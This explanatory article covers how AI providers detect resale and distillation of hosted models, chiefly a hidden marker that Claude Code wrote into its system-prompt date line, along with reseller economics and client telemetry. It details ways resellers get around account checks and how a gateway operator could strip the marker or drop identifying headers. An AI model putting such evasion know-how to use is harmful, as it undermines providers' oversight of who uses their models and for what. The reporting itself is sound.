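# Detecting Resale and Distillation of Hosted AI Models with Prompt Markers and Client Telemetry

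## What are resale and distillation of a hosted AI model?

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers. Customers use it over the internet and never hold its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. Most users of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini reach them this way. Hosting lets a provider decide who may use the model and on what terms, but a customer can still sell their access to other people (resale) or save the model's answers and train another model on them (distillation). Providers' terms forbid customers to resell access and forbid competitors to train on the output. A single request seldom reveals either practice, so providers look for further signals in the traffic and in the client, the program on the user's machine that sends the requests. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, covertly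 tagged some of its requests for this purpose.

### One request, two routes

When a programmer types "fix the failing test" into Claude Code, the client sends that message to Anthropic over an encrypted connection, along with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the contents of any files the task has touched. The system prompt contains instructions and context that the user usually never sees. The client also attaches a credential and a session identifier. If the reply contains an instruction to run the test, the client runs it and sends the result back in a new request. A small repair can take dozens of these rounds.

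Anthropic sees nearly everything on this direct route. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts what a provider sees into four kinds of signal: the prompts and outputs; the customer's identity (API key, email, payment card, billing address); the network address requests come from; and the customer's behaviour over time, such as volume or repeated templates.

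Now the programmer changes the base URL, which sets the server a client sends requests to (ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL in Claude Code). The new URL points to a gateway, a server that sits between client and provider and forwards requests. The encrypted connection now ends at the gateway, so its operator can read every prompt and reply. The gateway typically checks a credential that its operator issued, replaces it with its own Anthropic key, and passes the request on. Anthropic still receives the prompt, but it comes from the gateway's network address, and the account and payment card belong to whoever supplied the key.

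The client's information is also limited. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* states that Claude Code "can't tell which upstream you forward to", meaning the next server after the gateway. The guide also allows a gateway not to forward the session identifier. However, if the programmer signs in with a personal Claude login and the gateway forwards that login, Anthropic sees the programmer's own account.

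| Route | Who can read the prompt | What Anthropic sees of the sender |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Direct | Anthropic | The user's account, payment details and address |
| Company gateway | The company and Anthropic | Usually the company's account and server |
| Commercial router, such as OpenRouter | The router and the model's host | Often only the router's account and server |
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | Little or nothing |
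| Reseller's gateway | The reseller and Anthropic | An account from the reseller's pool and a rented server |

A request to Claude on Amazon's cloud platform goes to Amazon. CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers it will not share their inputs and outputs with the model's maker.

### Why people change the base URL

Most reasons for sending requests through an intermediary are ordinary. A company that runs a gateway can keep its provider key in one place, give each team a quota and track spending. Anthropic documents this use and offers a self-hosted gateway. Routers such as OpenRouter give an application one address for many providers' models, so it can pick the cheapest suitable model or keep working when one provider has an outage. LiteLLM, a free program, does similar work on the user's own machine. A researcher might run a local proxy to record what a client sends.

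A reseller here is a business that sells access to a hosted model without the provider's permission, usually through a gateway. Its customers change the same setting as customers of a legitimate gateway, and the gateway software may be the same too. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found that almost every reseller he examined used one of two open-source programs, one-api or new-api. He notes that many companies run these programs legitimately over their own accounts; the difference is whose keys the gateway uses.

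*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits what it calls shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model). It counts a service as a shadow API if the service sells access on its own credentials, does not disclose its upstream route and gets around the provider's regional limits. It excludes OpenRouter, gateways that forward a user's own key, and cloud platforms. These criteria are sensible, but applying them requires investigating the business behind the server, because the address in the base URL is not enough to tell whether a service meets any of them.

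### How resale works, and what it costs

Chinese developers call a reseller's gateway a transfer station. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to the station's address. They don't need a foreign bank card or a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location).

The station draws on a pool of accounts, which merchants register in bulk using foreign phone numbers from text-message services and virtual cards that pass Western billing checks. For each request, the gateway software takes a key from the pool, forwards the request, returns the reply and deducts the usage, times a multiplier, from the customer's balance. When the provider bans an account, the software switches to the next. According to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026),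 some resellers set up shell companies outside China, including in the United States, and use them to obtain business contracts from Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division.

Reported resale prices are very low. Providers bill by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Qian gives a usual rate of 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1, with discounts of 70 to 90 percent. Lenhard found $3,333 in Anthropic credit selling for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per official dollar, and median discounts of 94 to 98 percent at the ten cheapest stations he tracks. The best-known subscription prices come from the Washington Post in July 2026. Belanger (2026) relays them in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* as $1 a month for access to models that are officially free, and "as little as $12" for subscriptions that can cost $100.

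Part of the discount comes from gaps in the provider's pricing. Anthropic's $200-a-month plan allows far more use than $200 buys at per-token rates, so a reseller can split one plan into hourly quotas. Suppose ten customers pay $30 each. The reseller takes in $300 on a $200 plan, and every customer may still pay much less than the official token price. Resellers also open many API accounts to collect the $5 credit each new one receives, buy up unused quota and exploit educational discounts. Some accounts run on stolen cards and cost the reseller almost nothing, but Qian could not establish what share of accounts these are.

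The customer may also not be getting Claude. Zhang and colleagues tested whether answers from 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs matched the statistical fingerprint of the advertised model, and 11 endpoints failed. On one set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the shadow ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed fingerprint test does not prove the model was swapped, but customers who pay for Claude clearly do not always get it.

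A station's operator also holds logs of every prompt and reply, and logs of coding work make good training data. In May 2026, Qian called the systematic sale of logs unverified. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated that AI labs had bought such transcripts from resellers, though Anthropic is a party to the dispute.

Nobody has a good estimate of the resale market's size. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports, based on one occupant's account, that six of the roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building were resellers. CNAS found one Claude reseller with more than 50,000 transactions on its storefront.

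### What distillation is

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Take the question: "A shirt costs $40 after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before?" A weak student might add 20 percent back and answer $48. The teacher writes: "The sale price is 80 percent of the original, so the original was 40 / 0.8 = 50 dollars." Training runs through that answer token by token and adjusts the student's weights θ to make this sum smaller:

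$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability the student gives that token after seeing the question and the answer so far. If the student gives "50" a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The student learns very little from the shirt problem alone, but many thousands of varied problems with worked answers can teach it to reason backwards from a percentage.

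A lab that distils its own model can also train on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. An outsider usually gets only the text, but can still ask the teacher to invent training problems, clean a dataset or grade the student's attempts.

Labs often distill their own models because a small student costs less to run than its teacher. CNAS gives the examples of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI, which has offered customers tools for distilling its models. Providers forbid distillation by competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that a rival can use it to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them. The rival pays for tokens instead of the research and failed experiments that the provider paid for.

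Whether distillation is allowed is mainly a matter of contract. Belanger notes that distillation is not illegal and that leading American firms practise it too, while mass prompting of Claude to advance a rival model breaks Anthropic's terms. The stronger labels are narrower than those terms. Anthropic define "illicit distillation" as covert and industrial in scale, and the CNAS term "adversarial distillation" requires a foreign adversary. A small American start-up that quietly trained a competing model on Claude's answers would break the terms but fit neither definition.

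### Three different acts

Using a hosted AI model from an unsupported country, reselling access to it and training on its outputs can each happen without the others, though people often treat them as one offence in public debate.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused any entity more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that entity operates. People in China use Claude anyway. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* draws on interviews with academics and engineers there who preferred it for writing code. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she uses Claude from mainland China over a VPN, which is neither resale nor distillation.

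Resale often serves people who have no interest in training a model. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 research papers. Anthropic's September report describes a China-based studio that used resold access for fraud rather than distillation, running more than 20 dating apps full of fake personas driven by Claude.

A company in a supported country can train on a model's outputs through its own paid account, without a reseller. A lab can also buy transcripts without sending the provider any requests. In the oddest cases Anthropic describes, Chinese labs forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training, so the customers were using Claude without knowing it.

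The acts also leave different evidence. A network address in China is evidence of the user's location. Work from twenty unrelated people under one account suggests resale. Training happens later, on someone else's computers, so the provider has to infer it from the pattern of the prompts or from the finished model. Resellers make this harder by mixing distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

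### Why providers object, and why critics are sceptical

Providers have an obvious financial reason to detect resale and distillation. Bills charged to stolen cards go unpaid, and a competitor may sell a distilled model with similar abilities for less. The regional rules are largely Anthropic's own policy, which the company explains by citing national security. According to CNAS, US export law does not currently control answering requests over an API.

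Anthropic argues that distillation is a security risk because distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop a model from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and because foreign labs can pass the capabilities to their militaries. US agencies have taken a similar view. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the NSA, FBI and CISA jointly described distillation as "the core" of the accused Chinese companies' development strategy. Resale raises a separate concern even if nobody trains a model, because a provider has to identify a dangerous user to block them, and it can see only the transfer station they use.

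Critics point first to Anthropic's interests. The company made its February 2026 accusations while Washington was debating export controls on AI chips, and VentureBeat noted that it was among the most vocal advocates of restriction. Fortune (2026) reported accusations of double standards because Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. These criticisms are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't make Anthropic's accusations false. Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind those accusations.

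The size of the harm is also uncertain. CNAS, which wants sanctions, concedes that measuring what distillation adds would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. As for profits, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Fortune (2026) that copying could even confirm Claude's value as the original, because American businesses do not yet trust the cheaper Chinese models.

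Others doubt that blocking access works. An essay in Lawfare argues that being denied access pushed China to build cheap open models and give them away, and cites their rise to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter. Low prices alone might explain much of that rise. Qian objects that each new check has created a business that defeats it. Phone verification led to farms of foreign phone numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic began requiring some users to pass identity checks with a live selfie, and she describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to sit in front of the camera for these checks.

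## How did the hidden marker in Claude Code work?

Claude Code sends the model the date with every request, in a system prompt line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." From April to the end of June 2026, the client altered the line's punctuation if the user had set the base URL to a server other than Anthropic's, though the line still looked like an ordinary date. A changed apostrophe meant that the server's name matched a hidden list of Chinese companies, AI labs and resellers. Slashes instead of hyphens in the date meant that the computer's time zone was set to mainland China.

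The hidden marker in Claude Code used steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, by the web developer Thereallo (2026), includes the functions that produced the marker, so readers can follow the code from the first check to the finished line.

### From the base URL to the date line

The code first checked the base URL. If the user had not set one, or had set it to api.anthropic.com, the code wrote the plain line and checked nothing else. This applied to everyone who used Claude Code with its default settings. Thereallo's own computer had no base URL set, so it too would have sent the plain line.

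Only that one address counted as official. Any other address went on to the next step, whether it belonged to a company's gateway, a commercial router, a proxy on the user's own laptop or a reseller's server.

Next, the code extracted the hostname, the part of a web address that names the server. If a reseller's customer had set the base URL to https://gw.openclaude.me/v1, the hostname would be gw.openclaude.me. The code ignored the rest of the address, so "deepseek" appearing after the hostname would not have caused a match.

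It then compared the hostname with a list of domains, which has 147 entries by the count in Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*. A hostname matched if it was identical to an entry, or if it ended in a dot followed by an entry. The customer's hostname matches because openclaude.me is on the list. The dot prevents some accidents: notbaidu.com does not match the entry baidu.com. But the very first entry is just "cn", so every hostname in China's national domain matched, whoever owned it. (This also makes entries like antgroup-inc.cn redundant.)

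Some of the other entries belong to large Chinese companies such as Baidu, JD.com and the video site Bilibili, and some to Chinese cloud hosting services. Others, such as anyrouter.top, claude-opus.top and claude-code-hub.app, look like routers or resellers of Claude.

An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, offered a plausible reason to look for a shopping company's domain in the base URL, the setting that selects an AI server. The commenter said that some Chinese companies let their staff use Claude Code through a proxy on the company's internal network, so the base URL contains the company's own domain. The commenter cited an Alibaba employee for a similar arrangement there. Anthropic has not explained how it chose the entries.

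A separate test looked anywhere in the hostname for any of 11 keywords: deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim, zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. Most are the names of Chinese AI labs, and "xaminim" is "minimax" spelled backwards. Dashscope is Alibaba's service for running models, and volces is part of the web address of ByteDance's cloud. The hostname deepseek-test.example.com would match even though it ends in an unlisted domain.

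The code also checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two standard names for zones in mainland China. Because it compared names rather than clock times, the zones for Hong Kong, Taipei and Singapore did not match, even though they keep the same time as Shanghai. Users control this setting, so a laptop in Berlin would match if its owner had left it on Shanghai time.

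Finally, the code assembled the sentence, choosing the apostrophe based on the two hostname tests and replacing the hyphens in the date with slashes if the time zone matched. The reseller's customer, with a hostname on the domain list and a computer set to Shanghai time, would send "Today’s date is 2026/06/30." with a curly apostrophe.

### Eight versions of one sentence

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains several characters that look like an apostrophe. The marker used four of them. The table gives each one's Unicode number and the bytes that represent it in a request, written in hexadecimal.

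| Hostname result | Apostrophe | Bytes | Line in other time zones | Line in Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No match | U+0027, the ordinary typewriter apostrophe | 27 | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| Domain list only | U+2019, right single quotation mark | e2 80 99 | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Keyword only | U+02BC, modifier letter apostrophe | ca bc | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
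| Both | U+02B9, modifier letter prime | ca b9 | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

The line can use any of four apostrophes and either of two separators, which gives eight possible lines, or three bits of information. The three bits show whether the hostname is on the domain list, whether it contains a keyword, and whether the computer is on mainland Chinese time.

The client also writes the line at the top left for a direct connection, so a plain line does not show that the user kept the default base URL. Someone in Berlin using an unlisted company gateway would send the same line.

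The marker also does not record the hostname. All 147 domain entries share one bit, so baidu.com and anyrouter.top produce the same curly apostrophe. From the line alone, Anthropic could not have told which reseller a request came through, or whether the server belonged to a reseller or a large Chinese company.

Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) recommends checking for the mark by capturing the system prompt and inspecting its raw bytes, since a screenshot is not much help. Copying the text can also change the evidence. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026) points out that an editor or a logging system may convert punctuation automatically. Word processors routinely turn a typed apostrophe into U+2019, which is also the mark for a listed domain.

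Schmalbach rebuilt the logic on his own machine and ran it on five combinations of base URL and time zone:

| Base URL | Time zone | Resulting line | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | Europe/Berlin | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | The code stops at the first check |
| https://api.anthropic.com | Europe/Berlin | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | The code stops at the first check |
| https://proxyai.com | Europe/Berlin | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | The domain is on the list |
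| https://api.deepseek.com | Europe/Berlin | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | The hostname contains "deepseek" |
| https://deepseek.cn | Asia/Shanghai | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. | It ends in ".cn" and contains "deepseek", and the time zone matches |

In the fourth case, the apostrophe was not U+02B9, so DeepSeek's main domain was not on the domain list. A keyword covered the lab instead, and deepseek.cn matched both tests only because of the catch-all "cn" entry.

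These cases produce four of the eight lines. One case he did not run produces the plain apostrophe with slashes. A programmer in Shanghai who used LiteLLM on her own machine would have sent that line, because her base URL would point to "localhost", the standard name for the computer itself, and localhost matches neither list.

### How the lists were hidden

The program stored the lists of domains and keywords scrambled with two standard operations, XOR and base64, and unscrambled each list when needed.

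XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The program used it to combine the code number of every character with the number 91. For the entry "cn", this works out as follows:

| | c | n |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Character code | 99 | 110 |
| In binary | 01100011 | 01101110 |
| 91 in binary | 01011011 | 01011011 |
| XOR | 00111000 | 00110101 |
| As a number | 56 | 53 |
| As a character | 8 | 5 |

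The scrambling turns "cn" into "85". Base64 then encodes the result six bits at a time, using 64 common characters, so "85" becomes "ODU=". The real program joined the entries into one long string, separated by commas, and scrambled the commas too. That string begins with "cn,", so its stored form begins with "ODV3".

A programmer who searched the file for "baidu.com" would therefore not have found the list. The scrambling gave little protection beyond that. Applying XOR again with the same number restores the original, so combining 56 with 91 gives 99 again, the code for "c". The number 91 and the unscrambling function were both in the program, because Claude Code had to unscramble the lists to use them. Even someone who had only the scrambled text could have tried all 256 possible values of a one-byte key in a moment.

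Resellers were the obvious people to hide the lists from, since they might have checked whether their own domains were on them. Once Thereallo had published the decoded list, people could also use it to find resellers, and one Hacker News commenter planned to look through it for one worth using.

The marker's location protected it more than the scrambling did. Software normally reports such information in a labelled field, such as "uses_custom_gateway" with the value "true". Another commenter in that thread argued that the operator of a dishonest gateway could delete or rewrite a labelled field, but would have to take each new release apart to look for hidden marks. A reseller also has good reason to forward the system prompt, since Claude Code relies on its instructions. This protection worked only while operators didn't know where to look. An operator who has read Thereallo's post can restore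 the normal punctuation with one line of code.

### What the marker left out

The marker had only two inputs, the base URL and the time zone setting, although news reports implied that it located people by describing it as a tracker of Chinese users. Schmalbach found no code in it that looked up the computer's public IP address, examined its network interfaces, searched for VPN programs or queried the operating system to see whether a VPN was on.

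The code checked the time zone only after it had found an unofficial base URL, so a user in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic through a VPN got the plain line, with hyphens. The marker would have missed users like those WIRED interviewed if they used the official address, though Anthropic has other ways to look for them.

The marker's three bits also could not identify a person or a machine, and Penligent found no sign in the published code that it collected files or passwords or let anyone run commands remotely. However, Thereallo's excerpt shows that when the client has the user's email address, it adds the address in plain English next to the date in the system prompt. A gateway that forwarded the whole prompt would have passed on both the marker and the address.

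It is unclear whether users could have turned the marker off without changing their base URL. Claude Code has a documented setting, DISABLE_TELEMETRY, that stops it from sending operating statistics to Anthropic, but none of the functions that Thereallo published checks it. Penligent found no public documentation on whether the setting affected the marker.

Much less is known about whether or how Anthropic read the marker. Reverse engineering the client shows only what the client writes, and any code that read the marker would have run on Anthropic's servers. Schmalbach also did not capture any live traffic, and whether a marked line reached Anthropic depended on what the gateway did with it.

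Penligent thinks it reasonable to infer that Anthropic's servers read the marker, since it would be strange to build one and never read it. It is unknown whether a mark led to a ban, a closer look at the account or nothing at all. In *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, the Chinese security company Antiy considers it plausible that Anthropic used the marks to block users or send them to a different model, but says it cannot verify this. Antiy writes openly from the standpoint of China's national security and criticizes Anthropic harshly, so its caution on this point carries some weight.

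Some commenters on Hacker News suspected Anthropic of secretly giving marked users worse answers, but they offered no measurements. In principle, this could be tested fairly simply by sending Claude the same tasks many times with each of the eight lines and comparing the results. Even if the test found no difference, it would not show what Anthropic did with marked users' accounts.

### Who found it, and in which versions

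A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 made the first public report, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). The user posted it on 30 June in the forum r/ClaudeAI. In the title, which KOCPC (2026) reproduces, the user accused Anthropic of embedding spyware and trying to hide it.

Version 2.1.196 of Claude Code disabled Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device, whenever the user had a proxy enabled. KOCPC, citing Cybernews, reports that LegitMichel777 noticed this, reverse-engineered the program, and came across the marker.

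Thereallo published an analysis the same day that others could check line by line. Thereallo had been inspecting version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons and confirmed that the copy was genuine by its digital signature from Anthropic, timestamped 29 June. This rules out a third party having added the code to an unofficial download.

The two accounts also agree on the function names. *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), lists the function names in the Reddit post, including Crt, Zup, edp and Vla. Thereallo published functions with the same names. The names look like gibberish because developers usually run finished code through a tool that shortens every name.

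Schmalbach compared releases to find out when the marker was introduced. Version 2.1.90 stored the sentence as fixed text with a placeholder for the date. Version 2.1.91 built the sentence with a function that read the base URL. The marker was also present in 2.1.92 and, with different function names, in the Linux edition of 2.1.196. The Decoder dates 2.1.91 to 2 April 2026 and reports that the release notes for that version did not mention the check.

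Agentpedia reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan found the same behaviour in later versions (2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196), and Antiy's researchers found the same detection logic in the samples they examined. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that on 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected.

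Between them, Schmalbach and Khan checked both ends of that range but few of the versions in the middle. Anthropic could have removed the marker and later restored it, though nothing suggests that it did. If it didn't, the marker was in the latest version of Claude Code for almost three months before anyone wrote about it.

### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, explained the marker in a post on X, quoted by The Decoder. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" meant to prevent unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since "landed stronger mitigations" and had been meaning to remove the marker for some time. Belanger asked Anthropic for comment but had received none when her article was published.

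The lists broadly support this account. Domains like claude-opus.top would help identify resellers, and the keywords mostly name labs that Anthropic had accused of distillation or those labs' competitors. But the account does not obviously explain why the domain list included many ordinary Chinese companies and an entry matching every .cn address. Those entries would make more sense for enforcing Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, which Shihipar did not mention. Anthropic might also have included them because any Chinese server that relays requests to Claude is a possible source of training data.

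"Experiment" is also a little vague. Companies often test a new feature on a random fraction of users, or include a switch to turn it off remotely. The functions Thereallo printed contain no random selection or remote switch, and appear to have run for everyone with a custom base URL. One commenter on Hacker News suggested it was an experiment in a different sense, and that Anthropic may have wanted a snapshot of where resale was happening, knowing somebody would eventually find the code, but Anthropic has not published any such results.

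Shihipar dated the marker to March, but it first appeared in a public release on 2 April. He may have counted from the start of the work or from a trial inside the company. A gap of a few days would need no special explanation, but he did not name a day in March, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how long the gap was. Agentpedia treats the March date as unconfirmed because it found no source quoting Anthropic on it, but The Decoder quotes Shihipar giving that date.

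### The removal

Shihipar wrote that the team had already merged the change removing the marker, and that it "should be fully rolled back in tomorrow's release". He did not give a version number, but Agentpedia names 2.1.197. The Chinese database's range is consistent with this, since it ends at 2.1.196.

The timing leaves some doubt about whether 2.1.197 was the release Shihipar said would come the next day. Anthropic's *v2.1.197* release page is dated 30 June at 17:56. IT Home dates Shihipar's post to 1 July in China, which began at 16:00 UTC on 30 June. If the time on the release page is also in UTC, 2.1.197 was either already out when he posted or less than two hours away. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) dates it even earlier, to 29 June.

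His words fit the next version, 2.1.198, better. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates that version to 06:17 UTC on 1 July, which was still the evening of 30 June in California. A published comparison of 2.1.196 with 2.1.197, like the one Schmalbach made for April, would show whether 2.1.197 removed the marker. For now, the evidence best supports 2.1.197 as the first version without it, but 2.1.198 remains possible.

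Three descriptions of Claude Code versions 2.1.197 and 2.1.198 do not mention the date line. Anthropic's changelog entry for 2.1.197 has a single item, which introduces the model Claude Sonnet 5 and gives its price. For 2.1.198, Tech Dev Notes lists a new minimum version of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the removal of a browser-automation tool. A summary of both releases by Classmethod (2026), a Japanese software company, covers new features and fixes for network errors and logins.

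## What else does a client reveal about where its requests go?

Claude Code kept sending other identifying details after Anthropic removed the date marker. Anthropic documents most of them: a block of text at the start of the system prompt, some request headers, and telemetry, which is data the program reports to Anthropic about its use and environment. Claude Code's source code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, revealed a few more. Redirected requests also differ from direct ones in small ways that Anthropic could notice, though nobody has shown that it checks for them.

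Hardly any of these signals contain the base URL. Most identify the program that made a request or show that something changed the request on the way, so a provider would have to infer the route.

### The attribution block

Claude Code puts a short text called the attribution block before its system prompt. According to Anthropic, the block contains the client version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. *How Claude Code actually works*, an independent analysis of the compiled program, also found a field that records how the user started Claude Code, for instance in a terminal or from a script.

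When a request arrives at api.anthropic.com, the server reads the block, removes it and passes the rest to the model. With prompt caching, a provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next request starts the same way. If the block stayed in and kept changing, the starts would never match, so caching wouldn't work.

The server finds the block by its position as the first entry in the system prompt. If a company's gateway adds its own entry ahead of the block, the server leaves the block in and the model reads it along with its instructions. If the gateway instead joins all the entries into one, with the block still at the front, the server treats the whole entry as attribution and deletes it. Claude then works without Claude Code's instructions. If the gateway forwards the request to another company's model, that model receives the block as part of the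 prompt.

Users can turn the block off by setting CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER to 0. Anthropic describes this switch as a fix for caching problems, "not as a privacy control", because on a direct connection the full request goes to Anthropic anyway. That description is also fair behind a gateway, where the switch keeps the version and the fingerprint from whoever runs the model, but not the prompt.

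The block used to cause caching problems on custom base URLs. It included a token that changed with every request, so a company gateway that cached whole requests could never reuse one. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.181. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, listed the switch as new on 29 April. The switch was already at least a month old, because *How Claude Code actually works* found it in a version from before the March leak.

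Anthropic's server acts on the block in at least one case. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews Claude's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Requests to the classifier leave out the rest of the system prompt, so only the block identifies them as coming from Claude Code. Before version 2.1.229, turning the block off removed it from these requests too. When the API then declined them as unidentified, auto mode failed on every action it sent for review. The client now keeps the block on most classifier requests that go straight to Anthropic, even if the user has turned it off.

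### Request headers

A request also includes headers, which are labelled lines sent with it. One gives the name and version of the client, like the header a web browser sends when it opens a page. *How Claude Code actually works* found that others give the operating system, the type of processor and the version of the software that runs Claude Code.

The session identifier is also a header, and other headers identify agents. If a programmer asks Claude Code to compare three libraries, it may start three subagents, each with its own conversation. Their requests share one session identifier, but each subagent has its own agent identifier. If a subagent starts another, the new subagent's requests also include its parent's identifier. Anthropic warns gateway operators that these values identify an agent, not a person or a device. The identifiers could still help a provider count sessions, and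 an account with forty running at once probably has more than one user.

Since version 2.1.273, Claude Code can also send what Anthropic calls hint headers, which help a gateway schedule, cache or account for requests. They indicate, for example, whether a request belongs to the main conversation or a subagent, whether Claude Code has just summarised a long conversation to save space, and how many milliseconds each tool took ("Bash=742;Read=9"). They never contain prompt text or file contents. Version 2.1.283 added a random identifier that groups all the requests that serve one user prompt.

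Claude Code sends the hint headers by default when it connects directly to Anthropic. With a custom base URL, it sends them only if CLAUDE_CODE_GATEWAY_HINT_HEADERS is set to 1, because some proxies reject requests with unrecognised headers. A gateway can also drop any of the headers described here without breaking Claude Code, except for a few that the API needs for other reasons.

### Telemetry takes its own route

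Changing the base URL redirects only the model requests. Anthropic tells companies that Claude Code also sends version checks, telemetry and similar traffic outside the gateway, to Anthropic and to third parties such as GitHub. A reseller's customer in Shanghai would send prompts to the reseller while the same laptop contacted Anthropic directly. Anthropic would see the reseller's server address on the model requests and the customer's own address, or a VPN's, on the direct traffic. Nobody has shown that Anthropic links the two, which would require something that appears in both, such as a session identifier that the gateway had forwarded.

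Defaults differ by type of connection. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists them for direct connections and cloud platforms, in an edition that mentions version 2.1.126, from the spring of 2026. Its table has no entry for a custom base URL, but Anthropic's other documentation covers usage metrics on the two gateway routes.

| Connection | Usage metrics to Anthropic | Error reports to Sentry |
| :- | :- | :- |
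| Direct to Anthropic | On | On |
| Custom base URL | On | Not listed; probably on |
| Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS | Off | Off |
| Anthropic's self-hosted gateway, with the user signed in | Off | Not listed |

The company Sentry collects error reports for software makers. As an exception, usage metrics are also on by default for Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry when another product embeds Claude Code and manages the connection. The row for Anthropic's own gateway is based on Anthropic's overview of gateways, according to which signing in to that gateway disables the analytics that would otherwise go to Anthropic.

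Anthropic says the metrics cover speed, reliability and patterns of use, and don't include code or file paths. *Transparency & Trust*, an analysis of the leaked source code, lists events for every tool call, every permission decision, and copying and pasting. It also lists six destinations, including the analytics companies Segment and Datadog, whereas Anthropic's page lists only Anthropic and Sentry. One of the six is for full conversation transcripts, but according to Anthropic's page, the client sends a transcript only if the user runs the feedback command or answers "Yes" to a request for it.

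Setting DISABLE_TELEMETRY stops the metrics. Setting CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC stops much more, including error reports and automatic updates, and Anthropic warns that even a value of 0 or "false" has this effect. Anthropic's list of what the second variable stops does not include the attribution block or the session header.

Neither switch stops the client from contacting Anthropic directly to check websites. Before Claude opens a web page, the client sends the page's hostname to api.anthropic.com to check it against a list of unsafe sites. This happens on every type of connection and has a separate off switch. Anthropic states that the client sends only the hostname, but the server also receives the IP address the request came from, as with any internet connection. Someone using a reseller with telemetry turned off would therefore still contact Anthropic's server whenever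 Claude opened a page on a new site.

### The source leak of March 2026

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which Anthropic published on 30 March 2026, included a debugging file meant for internal use. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on Anthropic's cloud storage, and a user named Chaofan Shou soon found it. *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had copied the code more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. The company blamed human error in packaging and said the release exposed no customer data or credentials.

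The leaked code could not have revealed the date marker, which first appeared three versions later, in 2.1.91. If Shihipar was right that the experiment began in March, Anthropic had hardly any time after the leak to build the marker as a replacement for the signals the leak had spoiled.

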